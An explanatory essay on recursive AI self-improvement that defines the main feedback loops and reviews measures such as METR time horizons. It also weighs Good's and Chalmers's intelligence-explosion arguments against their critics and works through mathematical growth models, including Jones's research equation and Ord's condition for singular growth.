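# Whether an AI system's reasoning, applied to itself, can produce compounding growth, and what iterated amplification predicts

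## The loops by which an AI system can improve itself, and how growth is measured

An AI system improves itself when something it produces, such as an answer, a piece of code or a research result, goes back into the system or its successor and makes it more capable. Engineers now build such loops routinely. A loop might run out of gains after a few passes, add about the same amount every time, or speed up as it goes. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", and people have disagreed ever since about which of these outcomes to expect. They disagree partly because they have different loops in mind and measure growth differently.

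### Some terms from machine learning

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one fragment at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Training first adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next fragment in a huge body of writing, and then usually adjusts them further so that it gives answers that people or automatic checks score highly. After training, the weights stay fixed, and every user gets the same model.

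Training compute is the computation used to set a model's weights, and inference compute is what the trained model uses to answer questions. A developer trains each model once, but every question uses inference compute, and longer answers use more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also separately counts experimental compute, which is used for trial runs whose weights never reach a public product. It cites an estimate that such runs took 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

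A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes out before its answer. The model uses the earlier steps to produce each new one, so a long chain lets it use more inference compute on a hard question while its weights stay fixed. In distillation, the developer collects answers from a slow process, such as a very long chain of thought or a vote among many attempts, and trains a model to give those answers directly, which is faster. Distillation is also one of the two alternating steps in iterated amplification, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's scheme for building a stronger system out of many calls to a weaker one.

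Something has to decide which answers are good enough to train on. Anything that does this is a verifier in the broad sense, whether it is a program that runs the code, a proof checker, the rules of a game, or another model. Some verifiers are much more reliable than others. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, while a model that grades essays can pass a bad one. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) reserve "verifier" for checkers that come with a guarantee and call the rest judges. They observe that the strongest demonstrated self-improvement occurs where the checking is strictest.

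### Four loops

The loops differ in what changes in each round. A round is one full pass through the loop, and the improved system then starts the next round.

When a fixed model thinks longer, only its answer changes. In Self-Refine, a method from 2023, one model writes a draft, then criticises and revises it several times. The final draft may be much better than the first, but the model is unchanged for the next user. *What Improves, Who Drives It*, another survey (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), counts a revised answer, even a saved one, as a lasting improvement of the system only if the revision also changes something the system will use again.

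Training a model on answers it reached with extra thought makes the gain last, because the training changes its weights. In a method called STaR, the model writes out reasoning for a set of problems, trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and then tries again. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 learned by reinforcement learning instead, which makes rewarded outputs more likely in future. With either method, the retrained model can do immediately some of what used to take it a long chain of thought, and it can then think at length from that better starting point. The extra thought may not help it as much in the next round.

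A system can also rewrite its own code. Every working AI agent has a layer of ordinary software around it, called the harness or scaffold, which holds its instructions, memory, tools and stopping rules. All of this is text, so an agent with the right permissions can edit it. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that does so repeatedly. Changes to a harness persist from one task to the next even if the model's weights don't change.

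In the widest loop, AI does the research that produces a better successor. It writes training code, runs experiments and looks for better algorithms. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Code is only part of research, though, and people at Anthropic still chose most of the problems.

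The loops overlap in practice, since a better model from the research loop will also reason longer and more effectively about its own harness. But a gain in one part of the system need not improve another. A model can get better at competition mathematics every round while the human-written procedure that trains it stays the same. Liu and colleagues base their test on this distinction. They call the part that proposes, evaluates and applies changes the "improver", and point out that a better agent is not necessarily a better improver. Gains can compound only if some of them improve the improver.

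Loops also differ in how much people are involved. Chen and colleagues distinguish loops in which a person reviews every change, loops in which an automatic signal drives the changes while people audit the results, and loops with no human review. Nearly all the papers in their survey describe the second kind.

### What "recursive self-improvement" refers to

Writers use "recursive self-improvement" for almost all of the above. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, collected some of the uses in a research note. Everyone agrees that the term involves feedback from the capabilities of models to the improvement of models. For the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, any such feedback counts. Nathan Lambert, also an AI researcher, requires feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate keeps rising. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who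 wrote Anthropic's essay, require the system to be "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor".

Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes Clark distinguishing a "maximalist" version of recursive self-improvement, which is autonomous, from a "prosaic" version, in which the productivity of AI companies speeds up in a compounding way. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, objects to most current usage. When the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about the idea in 2008, he meant a running AI that rewrites the algorithm it is running on. Automated researchers who train a separate new model are doing something else, and Lermen thinks the difference changes some of the consequences.

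So by the loosest definition AI companies already qualify, while Favaro and Clark wrote in June 2026 that nobody did. The definitions also conflate automating research with accelerating progress. A laboratory with no human researchers could slow down if each new idea were harder to reach than the last, while one full of people could accelerate if its tools improved quickly enough. Cunningham and colleagues therefore avoid the term in their technical work and ask about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning a rising growth rate of AI capability with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or chips. This seems the better question because it is clear what one would have to measure.

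### Per round, per unit of compute, per year

"Super-linear" growth is growth faster than a straight line, so the term is only meaningful if the graph's horizontal axis is specified.

If a loop doubles a system's score each round, the score grows exponentially per round, but it can still grow linearly over time. For example, if the score starts at 1 and the rounds last one, two, four and eight months, it reaches 2 after one month, 4 after three, 8 after seven and 16 after fifteen, a gain of one point a month. Similarly, if each round uses twice as much compute as the last, the score grows linearly with compute. A loop that adds only one point per round can also accelerate over time if its rounds get shorter, for example from eight months to four and then to two.

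The length of a round, or generation time, varies greatly between loops. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay on the mathematics of such feedback, estimates it at decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology, months for a better method for the main stage of training, and seconds for a better scaffold. Depending on the loop, ten rounds can take anywhere from about a minute to more than a century.

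Growth per year can also be a misleading measure of self-improvement, because outside inputs grow too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of AI chips rises about 3.3-fold a year. If capability rose in proportion to chips, it would grow exponentially without any self-improvement. The definition of self-sustaining acceleration therefore holds outside inputs constant.

### The shape depends on the measure

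The shape of a growth curve depends on the choice of vertical axis as much as on the choice of horizontal axis. For example, researchers rate chess programs on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one and a lead of 800 to about a hundred to one. Chess programs have gained Elo points at a roughly steady rate, so their progress is roughly linear in Elo but exponential when measured by their odds against a fixed opponent. Both descriptions are correct, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that it is unclear which is better.

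For a more extreme case from engineering, suppose a machine fails once in a hundred steps, later once in a thousand, and finally never. Its mean time between failures rises from a hundred steps to a thousand to infinity, while its reliability rises only from 99% to 99.9% to 100%.

Whether growth is exponential can depend on the scale used to measure it. Elo is a logarithmic scale of odds, so odds that grow exponentially rise in a straight line when measured in Elo. A claim that growth reaches infinity at a finite date holds on both scales, because the logarithm of a quantity that rises without limit also rises without limit. It cannot hold on a scale with a maximum, such as reliability.

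Nobody has a scale of general AI capability on which every unit marks the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius marks the same amount of warming. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that without such a scale we cannot settle whether AI is improving exponentially or "hitting the wall". That is probably right about the shape of the curve by itself, but we can still answer narrower questions, such as whether progress on one fixed measure has sped up. Most of the evidence about self-improvement concerns these narrower questions and uses one of two measures.

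### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, which measures an AI system's ability by how long the tasks it can complete take people. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long their successful attempts take. It then runs the AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the system's chance of success falls as the human time grows. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

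People often misread this number. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it describes how hard a task is, and that an AI system which succeeds typically finishes several times faster than the human did. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand separate one-hour problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

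According to Anthropic, the length of tasks its models could manage rose from four minutes with Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to twelve hours with Claude Opus 4.6 two years later, while the doubling time fell from about seven months to about four. METR then ran short of hard tasks, and in May 2026 it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

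Even when the doubling time of AI time horizons is well established, the doublings may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A modest gain in ability within the easier range would produce explosive growth in a system's time horizon.

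The horizon also behaves somewhat like a mean time between failures. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that a system with an infinite horizon could do tasks of any length without error, provided they were the kind in the test. Such a system might still learn slowly or lack originality, and another system might do the same work with far less compute.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

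Another problem is that models soon score close to full marks on any single test, which then no longer distinguishes between them. To address this, the research group Epoch AI combined 41 tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch works out which tests are harder by comparing the scores of models that have taken several of the same tests, and a model rates higher for doing well on the hard ones. The scale is fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it has no maximum.

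The numbers are hard to interpret without test results. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4, rated about 126, scored 92% on a set of school-level word problems and 1% on a set of competition problems. GPT-5 scored 87% on the same competition problems and 25% on FrontierMath, a much harder set.

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a gain of ten points should be equally impressive anywhere on it. This is true in the sense that, in the statistical model behind the index, each extra point multiplies the odds of success on a given test by a fixed factor, much as an Elo point does in chess. When the index came out, Epoch found that five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. The same series of models could therefore form a straight line on a graph of the index and an exponential curve on a graph of time horizons, and a writer could choose either graph to describe growth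 as steady or explosive.

Both measures favour work that a computer can score. METR's newest results, published in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), cover much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the exponential trend continued on tasks that can be checked automatically. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Cunningham and colleagues allow for such a gap by separating the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to grow for the research loop to accelerate.

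## Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, premise by premise

Good's argument takes up a few lines of a long paper about the brain, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The paper also sets out a theory of how the brain stores meaning, because Good thought designers would first have to understand the brain or human thought better, though engineers have since made a lot of progress without that theory.

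People still use the argument. In September 2026, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, with scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*). But Good's "even better" could mean 1% better or a hundred times better, and he did not specify how long each machine would take to build the next.

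### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument so that critics could attack each step separately. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls a system AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human and AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Only behaviour counts, so it doesn't matter whether the machine is conscious. The premises are:

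1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++, unless a "defeater" intervenes, such as a war or a decision by people or machines not to build the next system. Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so someone could accept the whole argument and still expect fairly slow growth.

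For the first premise, Chalmers points out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose had argued that no computer could reproduce human thought, and Chalmers replied that the machine need not be an ordinary computer. In 2010 the premise was a bold prediction, and even Chalmers would have been surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years. Sixteen years later, it needs much less defence because language models can complete software tasks that take professionals twelve hours.

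The second premise depends on how people build AI. If they did it by copying human brains ever more exactly, they might get stuck at the human level. With machine learning, they can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Chalmers thought it would be a surprising coincidence if humans were already near the limit of possible intelligence, or if our ability to build minds stopped at exactly our own level. Yudkowsky's favourite example in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) is AlphaGo Zero, which far surpassed human Go players after three days of games against itself. This is some evidence for Chalmers's view, but Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it is weaker evidence about work that is hard to score.

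### A designer whose gains keep halving

Most of the difficulty lies in the third premise. Chalmers uses δ for the difference in intelligence between the first AI+ and its creator. Because this AI+ is better than its creator, it should be able to build a system at least δ better than itself. That system should be able to do the same, and a long enough chain of such systems reaches AI++.

Good's argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers describes this as the "most crucial assumption in the argument" and suggests it might fail if a 10% gain leads to only a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on.

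Suppose, for example, that human designers score 100 on some scale of intelligence and that their first machine scores 110. Later scores depend on how the gains continue:

| Machine | Every gain is 10 points | Every gain is 10% | Every gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2nd | 120 | 121 | 115 |
| 3rd | 130 | 133 | 117.5 |
| 5th | 150 | 161 | 119.4 |
| 10th | 200 | 259 | 119.98 |
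| 50th | 600 | 11,739 | just under 120 |

In every column, each machine designs a better one, without end. But in the last column the gains keep halving, so the total gain never passes 20 points, twice the first gain. (If the halving gains were percentages of the current score, they would compound slightly and the score would approach about 121.) So the ability to design better machines, which Good described, is not enough to guarantee an explosion.

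Faster designers would not change the limit. Chalmers considers a case where each design takes two years of the designer's own time and each machine thinks twice as fast as the last. The designs take two years, one year, six months and so on, which would allow infinitely many machines within four years if physics permitted. With gains of 10%, intelligence would pass every finite level in that time, while with halving gains it would still be below 120. Chalmers replies that a modest gain in intelligence together with a large gain in speed would have some of the same effects. That seems right, since a team of merely good researchers could achieve a great deal by doing a century's thinking in a year.

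Chalmers gives only a brief argument that the gains would not shrink. He suggests that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average human is relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average human designs nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Sceptics can accept that gains were proportionate then and deny that they stay proportionate through a long chain of machines. Thorstad also doubts that the difference between Turing and an average person was small, or that Turing's machines could design anything.

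These objections succeed against the example, but Chalmers does not need the thesis to hold indefinitely. Forty-nine successive gains of 10% multiply a score by more than a hundred. If that is enough to reach AI++, the thesis has to hold only over that range, and only for one kind of system that people can build.

### The return on reinvested thought

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats self-improvement as an investment. An AI does some cognitive work to improve itself, for example by finding a better algorithm, and the improvement lets it do more cognitive work. The outcome depends on how much additional work each improvement allows, compared with the work it took to find.

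He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up at the University of Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies away, and the halving designer is in this position, with a *k* of one half. If *k* is above 1, the number of neutrons grows exponentially. Fermi's team raised *k* to 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until they shut the reactor down 28 minutes later.

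The growth was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released after a delay. If *k* had been 1.0006 counting only the neutrons released immediately, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The two cases have the same return per round and differ only in how long a round takes.

One of the three possibilities Yudkowsky describes for AI is a "fizzle", in which *k* is below 1. Many computing problems need exponentially more computing power for each equal improvement, so an AI soon gains almost nothing from further work on itself. In this scenario, faster chips achieve so little that chipmakers stop building factories. So far, however, the supply of AI chips is growing fast. This does not prove that *k* is above 1, because investors, rather than the AI systems, are paying for the chips.

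If *k* is slightly above 1, the result is a "combustion", like the steady exponential growth of the world economy. AI gradually does more of the work and growth speeds up, but no single system improves itself fast enough to get far ahead of the others.

In an "explosion", *k* is well above 1. Yudkowsky cites human evolution as evidence that this is possible. It did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains were apparently not becoming exponentially harder to evolve. People have also never been able to use their discoveries to give themselves larger or faster brains, but an AI could. Yudkowsky calls the comparison "incredibly oversimplified". Its weakness is that improvements that evolved easily may be hard to engineer, or the reverse.

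The explosion scenario is also dated. It describes an AI that becomes able to work out the structure of proteins after vastly improving itself. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved that problem in 2020 without any such self-improvement.

### Ideas that get harder to find

The most direct reason to expect a low return is that researchers find the easy ideas first. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the remaining fish are harder to catch. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research will face the same decline, because the problems get harder regardless of who works on them.

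But the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years throughout that decline, because companies and governments put in ever more money and people. Thorstad calls this unsustainable, and for human researchers it probably is. In an AI loop, however, a better model adds to the research effort. Growth then speeds up if this effort increases fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty, and examples of ideas getting harder to find are not enough to show whether it will.

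Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance, for instance in chess, Go and weather prediction. He invites his opponents to name a plausible measure that shows consistent exponential growth. A year later METR published one, the time horizon, though it has problems too. Thorstad's chess and Go figures are Elo ratings, on which exponential gains in the odds of winning look linear, so the evidence depends heavily on the choice of scale and gives little support to either side.

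Thorstad's point about sustained growth is stronger. A 1960 model fitted the accelerating growth of the world's population and predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and Thorstad cites a projection that population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's model of an intelligence explosion follows a similar curve, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Anyone who accepts such a model has to explain why growth would continue through so many doublings. Chalmers has less to explain because he allows decades, but he still needs a long run of undiminished gains.

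### Bottlenecks, and the work of many people

A loop can also stall because something outside it fails to keep up. The AI researcher François Chollet argued this in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (November 2017). In Chollet's view, a brain is only one part of a system that includes a body, tools and a culture, so improving the brain alone achieves little. Self-improving systems are common, but as one part gets better, the others hold it back. Chollet's main example is science, which needs exponentially growing effort to make only linear progress.

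Yudkowsky answered that chimpanzees depend on their environment too, and this did not stop humans from becoming much more capable than chimpanzees. He agreed that recent scientific progress has been roughly linear, but blamed the way people organise science. He also noted that the world economy has grown exponentially because people find ways around shortages. That growth counts against Chollet's claim that real systems cannot sustain exponential growth. But it is poor evidence for an explosion, because economic growth of a few per cent a year is what Yudkowsky calls combustion.

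Yudkowsky also imagined AI researchers who think a thousand times faster, and guessed that progress might become fifty times faster. Thorstad points out that if nine tenths of a process speeds up and the rest can't, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. By the same arithmetic, a fiftyfold speedup requires about 98% of the work to go a thousand times faster. Experiments with large models take computer time however fast the researcher thinks, and they may well make up more than the remaining 2% of the work, unless faster researchers find ways to learn as much from smaller experiments.

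Some of Chollet's premises are out of date. In 2017 he wrote that AI systems were "hyper specialized in extremely narrow tasks", such as playing Go or classifying images. Today one language model can write software, solve mathematics problems and answer medical questions. Chollet later created ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that tests how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar tasks, and Willison (2024) reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the first version. Chollet also thought that an AI, like a single person, could not develop a better AI, but models already do much of the coding at Anthropic. His point about bottlenecks does not depend on either premise and remains a serious objection.

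The economist Robin Hanson doubted that one small group could get far ahead of everyone else. In a 2008 debate, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he used the example of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. Engelbart saw in 1962 that people could use computer tools to build better computer tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate hypertext, video conferencing and email, yet it never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. In the early 1970s it lost most of its funding and dispersed. Hanson attributed this lack of radical productivity to the fact that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which he said usually come from a large community of builders and users.

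Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop differed from an AI's in "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. Engelbart's tools helped his team, but the team still had to think with the same brains. Hanson was not convinced that AIs would have a greater cumulative advantage than human teams. The loop is tighter now that models write the software used to train their successors, and a company that runs thousands of copies of a model has something like a large community. But copies of one model tend to have similar ideas. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that adding agents and computing power to a problem also adds repetition and waste.

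The abilities that improve might also be the wrong ones. Chalmers shows that the argument doesn't need a single quantity called intelligence. It needs an ability, such as programming, that helps a system build successors with more of that ability, and improving it must also improve the other abilities we care about. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a study in which researchers gave AI agents questions from unpublished scientific papers, and the scientists who had written the papers graded the results. The agents could handle the engineering, but they did not respond well to feedback or recognise when an approach had failed. If building a better AI requires that kind of judgment, better programming may not be enough even to keep the loop going. The study tested the models of mid-2026, so it is weaker evidence about their successors.

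### The missing rate

Chalmers's three premises don't determine how quickly intelligence would grow. If each machine is 10% better than the last, the eighth is more than twice as good as the original designers. Reaching it takes eight months if each round of design lasts a month, or forty years if each lasts five years, and both fit "within decades". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that, even in a mathematical model, intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date only if the rounds also shrink rapidly towards zero length.

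Good's reasoning doesn't specify the gain per round or the length of a round. It is consistent with a *k* of one half or of two. We have to measure the return or estimate it from a model of research, and it may change as the machines improve. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the return in September 2026 and found it too low for self-sustaining acceleration, but rising.

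## The conditions under which gains compound

The simplest model of a self-improvement loop assumes that the speed at which a system improves depends on how capable it already is. With A for capability and t for time, the usual equation is

dA/dt = kA^r

The left side is the speed at which A rises. The constant k sets the overall pace and is unrelated to the *k* of a nuclear reactor. The exponent r determines the shape of the curve, because doubling A multiplies the speed of improvement by 2^r. If r is 0, a better system improves no faster than a worse one. Each doubling of A makes improvement 41% faster if r is 0.5, twice as fast if r is 1, and nearly three times as fast if r is 1.5.

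Suppose that k is 1 and A starts at 1:

| Time | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

Growth is linear when r is 0, slower than linear when r is negative, and between linear and exponential when r is between 0 and 1. It is exponential when r is exactly 1. When r is above 1, growth is singular, meaning that A reaches infinity at a finite date. Lowering r towards 1 only postpones that date, for example from t = 2 to t = 10 when r falls to 1.1. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) shows that any system that always improves at least as fast as the equation requires will reach infinity by this date, however irregular its improvement.

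In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord of Oxford University doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity. The model must stop being accurate before then, as exponential models of population growth do, but it could still describe much of the rise.

### Super-linear growth and self-sustaining acceleration

With r = 0.5, capability rises by 1.25 in the first unit of time and by 1.75 in the second. Progress would appear to speed up, even though the percentage growth rate halves over those two units, from 100% per unit to 50%. With r = 1.5, the percentage rate doubles by t = 1 and keeps rising.

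Any r above 0 gives growth that is faster than linear in time, but self-sustaining acceleration needs r above 1. The common argument that AI's gains must compound because AI helps to build better AI supports an r above 0, but it does not show whether r is 0.1 or 1.5. Bigger gains every year do not prove that r is above 0 if the laboratory also bought more chips or hired more people, because those raise k.

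### Research that gets harder

To say anything about r, we need a model of how research produces improvements. Most recent work starts from one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for how productive each one is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers repeating each other's work and getting in each other's way. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β, which is above 0, describes how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances.

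A fixed number of researchers can't sustain even exponential growth in this model, because the exponent on A is below 1. Jones explained the exponential growth of technology by exponential growth in the number of researchers. Technology then grows at λ/β times the growth rate of the research workforce. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, for example, a workforce that grows by 4% a year makes technology grow by 2% a year.

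AI changes this because better technology can supply more researchers. Suppose that AI systems can do research as well as people, and let A be their computational efficiency, meaning the amount of work they do with a given amount of computing. With C units of compute, the AI workforce is L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If compute stays fixed, δC^λ is a constant and the model reduces to the growth equation with r = 1 + λ − β, so r is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. When efficiency doubles, the AI workforce also doubles. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, r is 0.5 and the doubling makes progress 41% faster, but progress would have to become twice as fast to keep the percentage growth rate steady. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, r is 1.5 and progress becomes 2.8 times as fast.

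The weak point is the step L = CA, which treats a better AI as more copies of the same AI. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and regards the model as a lower bound, since AI systems could also become more intelligent. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that more workers can't always replace better ones. If they could, a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

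In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks that complement each other. AI progress increases both the share of tasks that AI can do and the amount of work it does per unit of compute on those tasks. Acceleration sustains itself only if both rise fast enough, because the slower one limits growth. If only efficiency rises, the tasks left to people become the bottleneck. With the degree of substitution between tasks that Tadepalli assumes, even unlimited AI labour could raise research output only about sixfold if AI could do half of the tasks, and about 370-fold if it could do 90%. If only the share of tasks rises, the same compute has to cover more tasks, so each gets less.

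AI never does every task in this model, but growth can still become singular if the share of tasks left to humans shrinks quickly enough. Growth can therefore accelerate without full automation of research, and in Jones's model full automation doesn't guarantee acceleration. The efficiency condition is a version of λ > β, and Tadepalli finds the case too close to the threshold to say whether it holds.

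### Multiplying along a loop and adding the loops

Cunningham and colleagues drop the assumption that λ and β are constant. They use elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input. They draw a diagram of what affects what, multiply the elasticities along each feedback loop, add the products and compare the total with 1. As technology improves, the percentage growth rate falls if the total is below 1 and rises if it is above 1.

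Their basic model has two loops. In one, the existing stock of algorithms directly affects how easy it is to find the next improvement. In the other, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems do better research. As an invented example, suppose the first loop has a strength of 0.4, 1% better algorithms make systems 2% more capable, and 1% more capable systems find improvements 0.2% faster. The second loop then has a strength of 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, and the total is 0.8, which is too low for growth to accelerate. If later systems are more useful as researchers and the 0.2 rises to 0.4, the total becomes 1.2 and growth accelerates. In Jones's model with AI labour, the two loops have strengths of 1 − β and λ, and their sum is r.

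This method partly avoids the problem that there is no agreed scale for capability. On a different scale, the same improvement in algorithms might count as 4% more capability. But then 1% more capability would speed up research by only 0.1%, and the product would still be 0.4.

Because the elasticities multiply, a single low one is enough to keep a loop from compounding. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the amount of training compute. If compute stopped growing, capability would eventually stop growing too, however good the algorithms became.

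In other loops, more capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. If we count chips as part of the loop rather than an outside input, growth can accelerate even when better algorithms alone would not be enough. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes both kinds of loop. In the paper's simulation, full automation of software research together with 5% automation in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. No laboratory has reached that starting point, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the wider economic loops to be slower than the algorithmic loop.

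### Growth spurts

A total above 1 today may not stay above 1. Cunningham and colleagues think that AI will probably be much better at improving some parts of the training process than others, and that this will cause "growth spurts".

Suppose that training a model involves two necessary processes, each of which uses half of the compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. Making that process twice as efficient cuts the total compute by a quarter. A tenfold gain cuts it by 45%, and a hundredfold gain by 49.5%. No improvement to that process can make training as a whole more than twice as efficient. A further 1% improvement in the process initially makes the whole about 0.5% more efficient, but only about 0.01% after the hundredfold gain, so the elasticity falls from about 0.5 to 0.01 even though AI is still as good at improving that process.

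A spurt can also end because the part being improved has little room for improvement. If low-level code already achieves half of a chip's theoretical maximum performance, its efficiency can at most double. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands and may still have much room to improve.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making a trained model run faster, and less with designing new architectures. If so, early measurements of AI-assisted progress could come mostly from parts of AI development that will soon stop mattering. But the remaining gains are in the bottleneck, so companies have a strong reason to use their AI systems on it. The spurt of progress continues if those systems can improve it.

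### Rounds that take time

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but in practice it happens in rounds. Each model has to go through training, testing and deployment before it can help build the next one. Ord shows that these rounds make singular growth much harder to achieve.

If r = 2 and k and A both start at 1, A reaches infinity at t = 1 in the continuous equation. If the system instead improves once a year, and each round adds A² to A, its capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million in the fifth year. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A is finite at every date because only a finite number of rounds can happen by then and each adds a finite amount.

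For A to reach infinity at a finite date, infinitely many rounds have to fit in before it. Write Tₙ for the generation time of the nth round and ΔAₙ for the gain it brings. Ord's theorem is that growth is singular if and only if

ΣTₙ is finite and ΣΔAₙ is infinite.

The rounds must shorten quickly enough that all of them together take a finite time, and the gains must shrink slowly enough, if they shrink at all, that their total grows without limit. A designer whose gains halve each round fails the second condition, however short the rounds become.

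An endless series of rounds can finish in a finite time only if the rounds shorten fast enough. If the first round takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all of them together take two years. If the rounds instead take one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit, even though the length of a round shrinks towards zero.

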